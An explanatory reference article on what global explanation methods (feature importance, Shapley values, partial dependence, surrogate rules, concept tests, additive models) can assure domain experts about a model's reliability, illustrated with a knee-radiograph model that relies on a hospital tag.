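# What global explanations can assure domain experts about a model's reliability

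## What is a global explanation, and what might it assure an expert of?

A global explanation is a summary of how a machine learning model behaves across a whole population of inputs. It may be a ranking of the features that most affect the model's outputs, a list of if-then rules that imitates the model, or a set of scores for concepts a person would recognise, such as a bone spur in a radiograph. Its readers are often domain experts (clinicians, lawyers, engineers, weather forecasters) who know the task well, may know little about machine learning, and have to judge whether they can rely on the model. Global explanations are part of explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods for making learned models understandable to people.

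### A knee model that relies on a hospital tag

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical case that illustrates most of the difficulty. An engineer receives a trained neural network that a hospital plans to use to detect arthritis in knee radiographs. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the image.

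A network can come to depend on a tag without anyone intending it. If most arthritic knees in the training data came from one specialist hospital, whose equipment stamps a tag on every image, the tag would predict the label, and training favours whatever predicts the label. *RoentMod*, a study of chest X-ray models, explains that hospitals, and care settings within one hospital, differ in how their images look and in how common a disease is, so a marker of the setting also helps predict the outcome.

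A cue is any feature, pattern or concept in the input on which a model's output depends. An expected cue is one that a sound model should use, according to domain knowledge. For knee osteoarthritis, the expected cues are the signs radiologists look for when they grade the disease on the standard Kellgren-Lawrence scale. *ClinNet* (2026), a paper on automatic knee grading, lists narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs (osteophytes), hardening of the bone under the cartilage, and bony deformities. The tag is a shortcut, or spurious cue, because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. In the data alone, a tag can look as good a cue as a bone spur. Adebayo and colleagues observe that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise, which is one reason to involve an expert.

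Researchers can measure how much a model depends on a cue, at least if they have thought of that cue. Adebayo and colleagues planted signals in hand radiographs, knee radiographs and dog photographs, tying each signal to one class, and trained models on these images. They added each signal to clean images that a model had placed in another class and counted how often the model switched to the class tied to the signal. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal and class.

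Real models have taken shortcuts of the same kind. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists models that used chest drains as a stand-in for a collapsed lung, and scanner identity that predicted hip fracture labels. According to *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, performance on hip fractures collapsed once researchers balanced the confounding variables. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained models that predicted from knee X-rays, with surprising accuracy, whether patients abstained from refried beans or beer. Radiologists know of no sign in the knee that a patient avoids refried beans, so the models must have used something else in the data.

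### Local or global, post hoc or by construction

A local explanation explains why a model gave one particular output. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) contrasts that "why" with the "how" of a global explanation, and adds that people often ask for a local explanation because they expected a different output. Which kind a person needs depends on the decision they are making. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives the example of a farmer choosing a planting date, who benefits from an explanation of the one relevant forecast, whereas officials who set water policy may want to know how the model behaves in general.

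*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) gives formal definitions for the case where the explanation is itself a simpler model. Call the original model $f$ and the simpler one $T$. $T$ is a global explanation of $f$ if it has low complexity and approximates $f$ well on a region $X_{\text{rel}}$, such as the inputs people intend to use $f$ on. It is a local explanation at an input $x^*$ if it meets the same conditions on the ball $B_r(x^*)$ of inputs within distance $r$ of $x^*$. Whether an explanation is global therefore depends on the chosen region. For example, a summary of the knee network over images that nearly all carry tags may not hold for a clinic whose images carry none.

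A post hoc explanation is one that a separate procedure computes after the model has been trained. The alternative is a model designed so that people can interpret it directly. Linear regression and decision trees are the usual examples, but Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, warn that even these become hard to interpret when they have too many input features for a person to grasp.

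*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a partly readable model for grading knee radiographs. One network, $g$, takes the radiograph $x$ and estimates ten clinical concepts, including joint-space narrowing and bone spurs. A small second network, $f$, computes the grade from those ten values alone, so the output is $f(g(x))$. A radiologist can change the value for a bone spur and see how the grade changes. The restriction did not reduce accuracy on this task. The typical error in the grade was 0.418 for the better versions and 0.441 for an ordinary network. Recovering the same concepts post hoc from the ordinary network gave a larger concept error, 0.68 compared with roughly 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

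However, the model is readable only from the concepts onward. The network that estimates joint-space narrowing is as opaque as any other network, and nothing in the design stops it from basing its estimate partly on a tag. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that models that learn spurious correlations can still achieve high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

### Why developers ask experts to inspect a model

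Safety engineers use "assurance" to mean justified confidence that a system will behave as intended where it is used. Reliability is narrower and means performing as required across the conditions in which people will use the model. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as consistently accurate and dependable results over time, which evaluators typically assess by accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. These figures are only as informative as the test data. The knee network could score very well on images that come from the same hospitals and include the tags.

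Assurance work has two parts, verification and validation, which Jia and colleagues define using definitions from an international forum of medical device regulators. Verification confirms that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation confirms that it is the right system for its intended use, which includes having requirements that suit that use. If the only requirement for the knee network were 90 per cent sensitivity on an agreed test set, the network could pass verification by relying on the tag. The fault would be in the requirement, and finding it would be part of validation.

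Conventional safety-critical software starts from written requirements, which engineers refine and check throughout development. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, contrast this with machine learning, where developers train a model on representative data, measure its performance against criteria such as the number of false positives, and repeat until they are satisfied with the results. These criteria cover the outputs, and nobody has written down that the network should grade the joint and ignore the lettering. Developers often use human performance as the standard, but Jia and colleagues point out that it varies between people and, for one person, over time. In knee grading, for example, *ClinNet* cites notable disagreement both between readers and between one reader's own gradings, especially in early disease.

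Jia and colleagues propose that explanations can help to make up for the missing specification. If experts can see that a model's predictions rest on valid clinical factors and agree with clinical knowledge, they can use their own judgement to validate the model directly. An example from McDermid and colleagues shows the appeal of this approach. Two neural networks predicted whether an intensive-care patient was ready to come off a ventilator, with similar accuracies of 86.5 and 87.1 per cent. A ranking of feature importance showed that the slightly less accurate network relied less on age and gender, giving them almost no importance, and more on factors a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths.

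Inspection can be as simple as looking for known relevant factors. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) describes domain experts doing this to check a model against the literature. The model had 301 rules for predicting risk, and body mass index ranked first. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes a more demanding check, in which forecasters may test whether learned dependencies are physically plausible on targeted case studies and extreme events.

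### What experts want to know

An early list of experts' questions came from the designers of a tool. Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018), in *RuleMatrix*, built a display of if-then rules for people with little knowledge of machine learning, and meant it to help them answer four questions:

1. What has the model learned?
2. How certain is it of each piece of that knowledge?
3. Which pieces does it use for a given prediction?
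4. When and where will it probably fail?

These were the designers' premises; they had not surveyed experts to find them. Only the question about a given prediction calls for a local explanation. For the others the tool relies on a surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate the one under study, so its answers are only as good as the imitation. Ming and colleagues measure that by fidelity, the share of inputs $x$ in a set $\mathcal{X}$ on which the rule list $R$ gives the same output as the model $F$:

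$$\text{fidelity}(R) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} [F(x) = R(x)]$$

where the bracket equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they differ.

The review by Liu and colleagues covers 22 studies of what health professionals want from medical AI. Twelve studies stressed local explanation, with professionals wanting to know which features counted in the case before them, how certain the output is, and what similar cases looked like. Six stressed global explanation. In those studies, professionals wanted to understand the model's decision logic, including its input features, its trade-offs and the boundaries between outputs, in a form that fits their own way of thinking. They also wanted to know when the model makes mistakes, for instance because it lacks part of a patient's history. The evidence on these global needs is thin for clinicians in particular, because both quotations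 the review uses to illustrate them come from a 2020 interview study by Hong and colleagues, whose participants worked in several industries, including software and social media.

Evidence is mixed on whether having a global explanation helps experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found studies in which global explanations improved understanding and reduced over-trust, and others in which they increased workload without improving performance. The favourable results tended to come from tasks with many variables whose link to the outcome was hard to see. Users who could check an answer by reading the source text needed a global explanation less.

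Liu and colleagues found that health professionals build trust when the features that most affected the output match their own sense of what is important. Similarly, some of Hong's practitioners treated an explanation as evidence for a decision when the model agreed with their mental picture. Trust built this way deserves some suspicion, because the agreement is between the explanation and the expert, and the model may be doing something other than what the explanation describes.

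### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what the expert already believes, and faithfulness is how correctly it represents what the model computes. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. Its authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but the paper is not a statement of the agency's policy. In their example, a flawed classifier separates sick from healthy patients by patient information in the background of the image, and a heatmap highlights that background. The heatmap scores low on plausibility when measured against the outline of the tumour, even though it correctly describes the classifier.

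That implausible heatmap is useful to the expert because it exposes the fault. The dangerous case is a ranking that puts joint-space narrowing first when the network actually relies on the tag. A radiologist who agrees with the ranking has confirmed that it is plausible, but cannot tell from the ranking alone whether it is faithful.

Lago and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, but separate terms are useful because a surrogate can match a model's outputs while computing them differently. For example, if the tagged images in a test set are mostly the ones with narrowed joints, a rule list that grades by joint space will agree nearly every time with the network that relies on the tags.

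### Five claims of rising strength

A radiologist who sees joint-space narrowing at the top of a global explanation and feels reassured could be reassured of any of five claims. The division into five is this reference's own, and later sections test the claims.

1. The explanation describes the model: the network computes its grades in the way the ranking represents.
2. The expected cues carry weight: a change in the joint space or the bone spurs changes the grade.
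3. No other cue matters materially: neither a tag, nor the scanner, nor anything else outside the expected list shifts the grade enough to affect a decision.
4. The model uses the cues correctly: they act on the grade in the direction and combination that radiologists would support, throughout the conditions of use.
5. The model will hold up in use: it will perform as required on the patients, equipment and images it meets after deployment.

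Good evidence that a model uses an expected cue can leave other claims about the model unsettled. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) reports a test in which researchers withheld the joint-space evidence from a knee-grading system. The share of grade 4 knees that the system identified fell from 88 per cent to zero, and the share of grade 3 knees fell from 76 to 19 per cent. The system clearly relies on joint space, but the test does not measure how much it relies on the cues left in place. The system's "bone spur" may also differ somewhat from a radiologist's, because the part that grades bone spurs agreed only modestly with manual labels on test images, with an average kappa of 0.38 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give). *Mask of Truth*, a study that masked parts of medical images, found a related problem in glaucoma detection, where a model could focus on the correct region without using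 the correct feature.

Each claim goes further beyond the summary the expert sees, but the claims don't strictly follow from one another. A network that relies on the tag might perform well for years in a hospital that keeps tagging its images the same way. A network that grades from the right cues in the right way can still fail at a clinic whose radiographs are too poor to show the joint space.

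## How do the main methods summarise a whole model?

A model with thirty inputs is a function over a thirty-dimensional space, which nobody can view whole. Global explanation methods summarise it, usually by averaging over the patients, the other inputs, or the images in one class. The conclusions an expert may draw depend on what the method averages over. This is easy to check with a toy model small enough to understand completely.

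Take a model with two inputs, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the other, whose output is their product:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$$

Suppose that $x_1 = +1$ means a knee radiograph shows a narrowed joint space, $x_2 = +1$ means it carries a hospital tag, and an output of +1 means arthritis. On tagged images, the model correctly diagnoses arthritis when the joint space is narrowed. On untagged images, it diagnoses arthritis when the joint space is not narrowed. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Both inputs matter on every image, since changing either one reverses the diagnosis.

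### Scrambling one feature at a time

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one feature carries no information. The analyst records the model's error on a data set, shuffles one column so that each patient receives some other patient's value, and records the error again. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the result as a ratio, which they call model reliance:

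$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

Here $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the expected loss on intact data, and $e_{\text{switch}}$ is the expected loss when the feature's value comes from a different, randomly drawn case. A ratio of 1 means scrambling the feature doesn't change the expected loss, and a ratio of 2 means the loss doubles. The ratio can be below 1, for instance when a model treats a feature as positively correlated with the outcome but the true correlation is negative.

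In the toy model, shuffling $x_1$ changes its value half the time, which reverses half of the diagnoses. If the error rate was 10 per cent before the shuffle, it is 50 per cent afterwards, so the model's reliance on joint space is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Its reliance on the tag is also 5. A radiologist can justifiably conclude that, on data like these, the model's accuracy depends heavily on joint space. But she can't learn from the score whether narrowing counts for or against arthritis, or that this depends on the tag.

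The score also describes only one model. Fisher and colleagues point out that many models may fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features. They therefore define model class reliance as the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given kind whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of a reference model's. They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary model for predicting whether an offender will reoffend. They could not study COMPAS directly, so they examined models that predict its scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of these stand-in models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

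Correlated features cause a different problem. Shuffling height but not weight produces patients with a child's height and a large adult's weight, so the model has to extrapolate to people unlike any in its training data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) argues that this makes the explanations unreliable. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for the problem. In its simulations, extrapolation inflated the scores of two correlated features but not those of the independent features.

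One remedy is to shuffle only among similar patients, for example moving heights between people of about the same weight. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that this can instead understate how much the model relies on a feature. The restricted score estimates how much accuracy would fall if developers dropped the feature and retrained the model. That fall is small if another feature carries nearly the same information, even when the existing model relies heavily on the dropped one. *Trustworthy Feature Importance* offers a newer compromise. It converts each feature to a normal distribution, permutes the converted values under restrictions, and converts them back. This preserves the joint distribution of the data under a stated assumption about how the features depend on one another. An expert using a ranking of correlated features should therefore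 find out which kind of shuffle produced it.

### Averaging the credit for single predictions

SHAP, a widely used method of local explanation, divides the credit for one prediction among the features. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, set out the calculation in its most common form. For a patient $x$ and a set of features $S$, let $v_S$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the patient's values and the rest take values drawn from the data:

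$$v_S(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{S^c})]$$

The credit for feature $i$, out of $d$ features, is the change in $v$ when $i$ joins the set, averaged over the sets it could join:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq [d] \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left( v_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - v_S(x) \right)$$

To obtain a global score, practitioners drop the signs and average over the data, which gives the mean absolute Shapley value $\mathbb{E}|\phi_i(x)|$.

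The toy model is small enough to do by hand. With no feature known, the average output is 0. With joint space alone known it is still 0, because the unknown tag is as likely to reverse the diagnosis as to leave it. The same goes for the tag alone. With both known, the output is $x_1 x_2$. Joint space therefore adds 0 when it joins the empty set and $x_1 x_2$ when it joins the tag, so

$$\phi_1(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} x_1 x_2$$

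Its absolute value is 0.5 on every image, so the mean is 0.5, and the tag scores 0.5 as well.

A different model, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, has the same scores, but in it a narrowed joint always counts towards arthritis, whether or not the image has a tag. A bar chart of mean absolute Shapley values can't distinguish the two models. It shows only that joint space moves individual predictions by 0.5 on average, in one direction or the other. Plotting the signed values for each image would reveal the difference, because in the other model narrowed joints would sometimes get +0.5 and sometimes −0.5.

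Practitioners often discard features with small average Shapley values, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this is not always safe. They construct a function on data that lie on a ring in two dimensions. The function varies with the first feature, yet that feature's Shapley value is zero at every point on the ring. This happens because the calculation mixes values from different cases and so evaluates the function off the ring, where they chose its values to cancel the effect. They built the example deliberately, so it doesn't show how often real models behave this way. They propose shuffling every column of the data separately before computing the values, which takes little computation, and prove that a small average then justifies dropping the feature.

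### Drawing an average curve

Importance scores are single numbers and say nothing about shape. A partial dependence curve plots the model's average output as one feature changes. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, give the formula, in which $x_S$ is the feature of interest and $x_C$ stands for all the others:

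$$\hat{f}_{pdp}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{x_C}\left[\hat{f}(x_S, x_C)\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{f}(x_S, x_C^{(i)})$$

The analyst gives every patient the same value for the feature, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide to clinical uses, includes a curve for the ST slope, a measurement from an electrocardiogram. Predicted risk is low for an upward slope and higher for a flat or downward one. A cardiologist can check that direction against what she knows, which she could not do with a ranking.

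In the toy model, if joint space is set to narrowed on every image, the model outputs +1 for the half with a tag and −1 for the other half, so the average is 0. If joint space is set to normal, the signs swap and the average is still 0. The curve for joint space is a flat line at zero, and so is the curve for the tag.

Each curve shows only that the output, averaged over these images, does not change with that input. Either input can still reverse every diagnosis. A radiologist who saw only the first curve would wrongly conclude that the model ignores joint space, and might reject it for missing the main expected cue. A safety engineer who saw only the second might approve the model, having wrongly concluded that the tag has no effect. The engineer's mistake is more dangerous because it puts a faulty model into use. Palar and colleagues describe such a "misleadingly flat profile" as a serious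 hazard in safety-critical cases.

The usual remedy is to draw the individual curves before averaging them. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the output for one patient changes as one feature varies while the patient's other features stay fixed. *midr* (2025), which describes software for interpreting black-box models, notes that differences in shape between these curves indicate interactions. In the toy model, the curve rises from −1 to +1 for every tagged image and falls from +1 to −1 for every untagged image, and the flat line is the average of these curves.

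ICE curves show that a feature's effect depends on something else, but the analyst still has to find out what. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* recommends plotting separate curves for groups defined by a second feature. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes two-way partial dependence, in which two features vary together and the rest are averaged. In the toy model, a two-way plot of joint space and tag reproduces the whole function. But a model with thirty features has 435 pairs of features, and an expert will not look at all those plots.

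Palar and colleagues therefore propose numbers to show where to look. A common importance score for partial dependence is the standard deviation of the average curve, which is 0 in the toy model. They take the standard deviation of each ICE curve and average those, which gives 1. They also measure interaction by the spread of these standard deviations across curves. In the toy model that spread is zero because the rising and falling curves are equally steep, so the measure misses the interaction and the plot is still worth looking at.

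### Why the scores disagree

The three methods give joint space three different verdicts, and Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, explain why. When the inputs are independent, any reasonably well-behaved model splits into a constant, a separate effect for each feature, an effect for each pair, and so on:

$$F(x) = f_{\emptyset} + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \cdots$$

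In the toy model, the constant and the separate effects are zero, so only the pair term remains. Partial dependence shows a feature's separate effect and omits the pair term. The Shapley value gives the feature half of the pair term. Permutation includes the whole pair term, because it scrambles one feature while the others keep their values.

Herbinger and colleagues also trace disagreement to correlated inputs. Some versions of SHAP fill in a missing feature from the whole data set, and others only from cases that resemble the patient. Their example contains the terms $X_3 + 2X_4$, with $X_3$ and $X_4$ correlated. The first kind gives $X_4$ an effect of $2x_4$. The second kind adds the expected value of $X_3$ given $X_4$. It would add this amount even if the model did not use $X_4$, so a feature can appear important merely because it predicts another one.

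Their solution is to divide the inputs into regions in which the explanations agree, and to explain each region separately. For the toy model, such an algorithm would separate tagged from untagged images. Joint space would have a positive effect in one region and a negative effect in the other, and a radiologist would see the fault at once. There have to be few regions for people to read the result. The regions also have to be defined by recorded features, so the algorithm can't split on the tag if nobody has recorded which images have one.

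### Imitating the model with rules

A global surrogate replaces the model with a decision tree or a set of rules that people can read in full. To build theirs, Ming and colleagues estimate the distribution of the training data, draw new cases from it, have the original model label those cases, and train a rule list on the results. The new cases help the rules imitate the model on inputs outside the training set. A filter then removes rules that apply to too few cases or predict the model's label with too little confidence. The list is ordered, and a rule applies only when no earlier rule does, so an expert who reads a later rule alone will misunderstand it.

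Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, use a different form, with rules nested two deep. The outer condition picks out a group, such as defendants charged with a felony, and the inner rules describe how the model treats that group. The algorithm they build on searches for a rule set that scores well on two goals, being easy to read and imitating the model. For the second, they define the relative error between an explanation $E$ and a black-box model $B$ as the expected loss over the data distribution $p(x)$:

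$$L(E, B) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\left[\ell(E(x), B(x))\right]$$

Fidelity is then $1 - L(E, B)$. If $\ell$ simply counts disagreements, this is the share of agreement that Ming and colleagues use.

If a surrogate has 95 per cent fidelity, the expert can say that its rules give the model's answer on 95 per cent of cases like those tested, but not that the model follows those rules. The disagreements may also be concentrated in one group. If one clinic supplies 3 per cent of the cases, the rules could disagree with the model on every one of that clinic's patients and still reach 97 per cent fidelity.

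Keeping a tree small enough to read also limits how accurately it can imitate the model. A tree with one split can't do better than 50 per cent fidelity on the toy model, whichever input it uses. A tree with two levels of splits can match the model perfectly by predicting arthritis when the joint is narrowed and the image has a tag, or when neither is true. But a common algorithm for growing trees might not find this tree, because it chooses one split at a time and neither input looks useful alone. Ming and colleagues note that a small surrogate may imitate a complex model badly, while an accurate one may need a tree of over 100 nodes, which is hard to understand.

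### Testing for a concept the expert names

Pixels make poor units of explanation for radiologists, who think in terms of features such as bone spurs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which lets an expert define a concept by examples and measure how a trained network responds to it. The procedure has five steps.

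1. The expert collects images that show the concept, and a set of random images for comparison. About 30 images were enough in one of their experiments.
2. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer, which are the numbers that the layer passes on to the next.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, $v_C$, is the concept activation vector, and moving along it means "more of the concept".
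4. For each image $x$ of class $k$, the analyst calculates how the class score would change with a small step in that direction. If $a(x)$ is the layer's activations and $h_k$ computes the class score from them, this directional derivative is $S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C$.
5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which the derivative is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

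Even an arbitrary set of images yields a direction, so the scores need a significance test. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. In a network that recognises zebras, a high score for "dotted" failed this test, while the score for "striped" passed.

They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that belongs to a more severe grade scored relatively high. This fitted the network's known error of often grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. The result would justify her in saying that, for most grade 1 images, slightly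 more of this sign would raise the network's score for grade 1.

The TCAV score counts signs and ignores sizes, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image gets the maximum score of 1. The score can also hide interactions between concepts. Suppose a network's layer represented joint-space narrowing and a tag as two directions, and the network's output were their product. Among the images it calls arthritic, half have both properties and half have neither. More narrowing would raise the output on the first half and lower it on the second, giving a TCAV score of 0.5. The test treats 0.5 as no effect, so the analyst would discard a concept on which every diagnosis depends.

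The straight boundary in step 3 is another restriction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its training doesn't require a plane to separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows, so "striped" may have no single direction. The paper replaces the plane with a curved boundary around the regions where the concept is mostly present, and scores a class by the share of its images that fall inside. The score shows that the network's representation is associated with the concept, but it doesn't measure whether changing the concept would change the output.

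Sensitivity also does not show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for an output. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, address this by erasing concepts from the network's internal representation. For each image, they search for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when all other listed concepts are erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. They then count how often each set occurs across many images, including satellite photographs, and present the counts as a histogram. A set may contain several concepts, so the histogram can show concepts working together. In the toy model, if erasing an input means setting it to zero, erasing either input makes the output zero, so the smallest sufficient set contains both.

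Checking every combination of concepts would take too long, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. Their experiments support this assumption, but it could fail if a concept counts against the prediction. Their method also replaces the expert's example images with captions. A model trained on both images and text converts the captions into concept directions, so nobody has to collect images, but someone still has to list the concepts.

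### Discovering concepts without a list

Unsupervised methods try to avoid that list. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, survey them. The earliest they describe cuts images into patches, records the network's activations for each patch and groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm. An analyst can then look at the patches in a group and see that they all show, for example, car tyres. Later methods factorise the activations instead. If the rows of a matrix $H$ hold the activations of many patches, non-negative matrix factorisation looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

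$$H \approx W V$$

Each row of $V$ is a concept direction, and $W$ gives the strength of each concept in each patch. Other methods represent each concept with a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single direction, or segment the images first so that the patches follow object outlines. Most methods then score each concept's importance using Shapley values, gradients or another sensitivity measure.

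Sparse autoencoders, which researchers first used at scale on large language models and have recently applied to vision models, find many more directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $h$ from a large stock of directions $d_j$, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j(h)\, d_j, \qquad \text{minimising } \; \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j(h)|$$

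Here $b$ is a constant, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version, and the strengths $a_j$ are mostly zero. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. A larger $\lambda$ therefore gives sparser explanations that miss more of the original activations. Some versions enforce sparsity differently, for instance by keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

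In either case a person names the concept, usually after looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. From these inputs, an expert can conclude that the network has a direction that responds most strongly to patches like the ones she saw. Calling it "bone spur" is a stronger claim, because the direction may respond just as strongly to things she has not seen.

The advantage over TCAV is that a hospital tag might turn up as a concept without anyone having thought of it. But the tag might also be missed if it contributes little to the reconstruction, or be merged with something else. This partly depends on the number of concepts, which Kumar and Ahuja say earlier work set arbitrarily. They propose choosing the number by how faithfully the resulting explanation reproduces the network's outputs. In their tests, many visually convincing explanations did not reproduce those outputs faithfully.

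### Grouping explanations of single cases

An analyst can also compute a local explanation for each of many cases and group the results. With tabular data, each case's Shapley values form a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors. The expert then sees a typical explanation for each cluster and the number of cases in it. This can reveal, for example, that a model bases its predictions for 8 per cent of patients on quite different features from the rest, which a single overall average would not show.

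However, clustering can only separate cases whose explanations differ. In the toy model, the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) for every arthritic diagnosis and (−0.5, −0.5) for every other diagnosis. Clustering them therefore only sorts the images by diagnosis, which puts tagged images with narrowed joints in the same group as untagged images with normal joints. Clustering the ICE curves for joint space would separate tagged from untagged images, so the choice of local explanation matters as much as the grouping.

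Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, merge local explanations of images into rules. For each image, they search for minimal sets of patches that keep the class score above 90 per cent of its original value when they blur everything else. They name the patches by matching them to similar images on which people have labelled the parts, so that a set becomes "head, wing and beak". Then they choose the set of parts that accounts for the most images, remove those images, and repeat. The result is a short list of rules, each with a percentage, which an expert can read as "For this share of the images, these parts alone were enough for the network to recognise the bird."

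The matching labelled 84 per cent of segments correctly on average, so about one in six names is wrong. More important for assurance, Rathore and Tadepalli also produce rules about how parts are arranged, such as "head above body", and remove those that involve the background because they found them uninformative. This makes sense for describing a bird, but in a radiograph a hospital tag is part of the background, so the same choice would remove the evidence of the fault.

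### Models that contain their own summary

With a post hoc summary, the expert always has two objects to worry about, the model and the description of it. Some models are built so that the description is part of the calculation. A generalised additive model keeps only the constant and the separate effects from the decomposition above:

$$F(x) = f_{\emptyset} + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

The curve for joint space now shows its exact contribution to the score for every patient, not an average. A radiologist can say that narrowing of a given amount adds a given amount to the score, whatever the other inputs are. Ming and colleagues describe a healthcare project that used logistic regression, a simple additive model, instead of a more accurate neural network, because the experts thought the opaque network too risky to use on patients.

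An additive model cannot represent $x_1 x_2$. Its best approximation is zero everywhere, which is useless for diagnosis. But ordinary accuracy tests reveal that failure, whereas the flat partial dependence curve hid a strong effect in a working model. Developers can recover the interaction by adding a term for the pair, which gives the expert one more plot to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead proposes a model that is additive within separate regions, and finds those regions by measuring how much a feature's effect varies from case to case. The toy model needs only two regions, with an output of $x_1$ on tagged images and $-x_1$ on untagged ones.

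A curve in an additive model describes the model rather than the disease. If older patients in the training data more often had an unrecorded condition, the curve for age may include the effect of that condition.

Concept bottleneck models, such as the knee-grading model of Koh and colleagues, apply the same idea to images. If the part that turns the estimated concepts $c_j$ into a grade is linear, the grade is

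$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_j w_j c_j$$

and the weight $w_j$ is exactly what one more unit of concept $j$ adds. The estimates themselves may still depend on a tag. Crabbé and van der Schaar raise a practical objection: developers must choose the concepts before training, which assumes they already know what matters for the task. For knee grading there is an established list. For a new task there may be none, and a post hoc method can test concepts that occur to people only after the model exists.

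The table compares what each method keeps and loses. An unlisted cue, such as the tag, is one that nobody has supplied as a feature, concept or label.

| Method | What it reports | Direction | Interaction | Subgroup | Unlisted cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Rise in error when one feature is scrambled | Left out | Counted, but not identified | Averaged away | Left out |
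| Mean absolute Shapley value | Average size of a feature's credit | Left out | Shared between features, but not identified | Averaged away | Left out |
| Partial dependence curve | Average output as one feature changes | Shown on average | Averaged away | Averaged away | Left out |
| ICE curves | Output for each case as one feature changes | Shown for each case | Visible, but the other feature is not identified | Visible as differing curves | Left out |
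| Surrogate tree or rules | Readable rules that match most outputs | Shown | Shown if the rules are long enough | Small groups may be missing | Left out |
| TCAV | Share of a class's images on which more of a concept raises the score | Shown, without size | Can cancel to "no effect" | Averaged away | Left out |
| Discovered concepts | Recurring patterns in a layer, usually with importance scores | Depends on the importance score | Usually left out | Rare patterns may be missing | May appear, but a person must recognise it |
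| Grouped local explanations | Typical explanations and how many cases each covers | Depends on the local method | Shown only if it changes the local explanations | Shown if the group forms its own cluster or rule | Left out unless the local method can register it |
| Additive model | Exact contribution of each feature | Shown | Absent unless developers add pair terms | Absent unless developers add pair terms or regions | Can act through a correlated feature |
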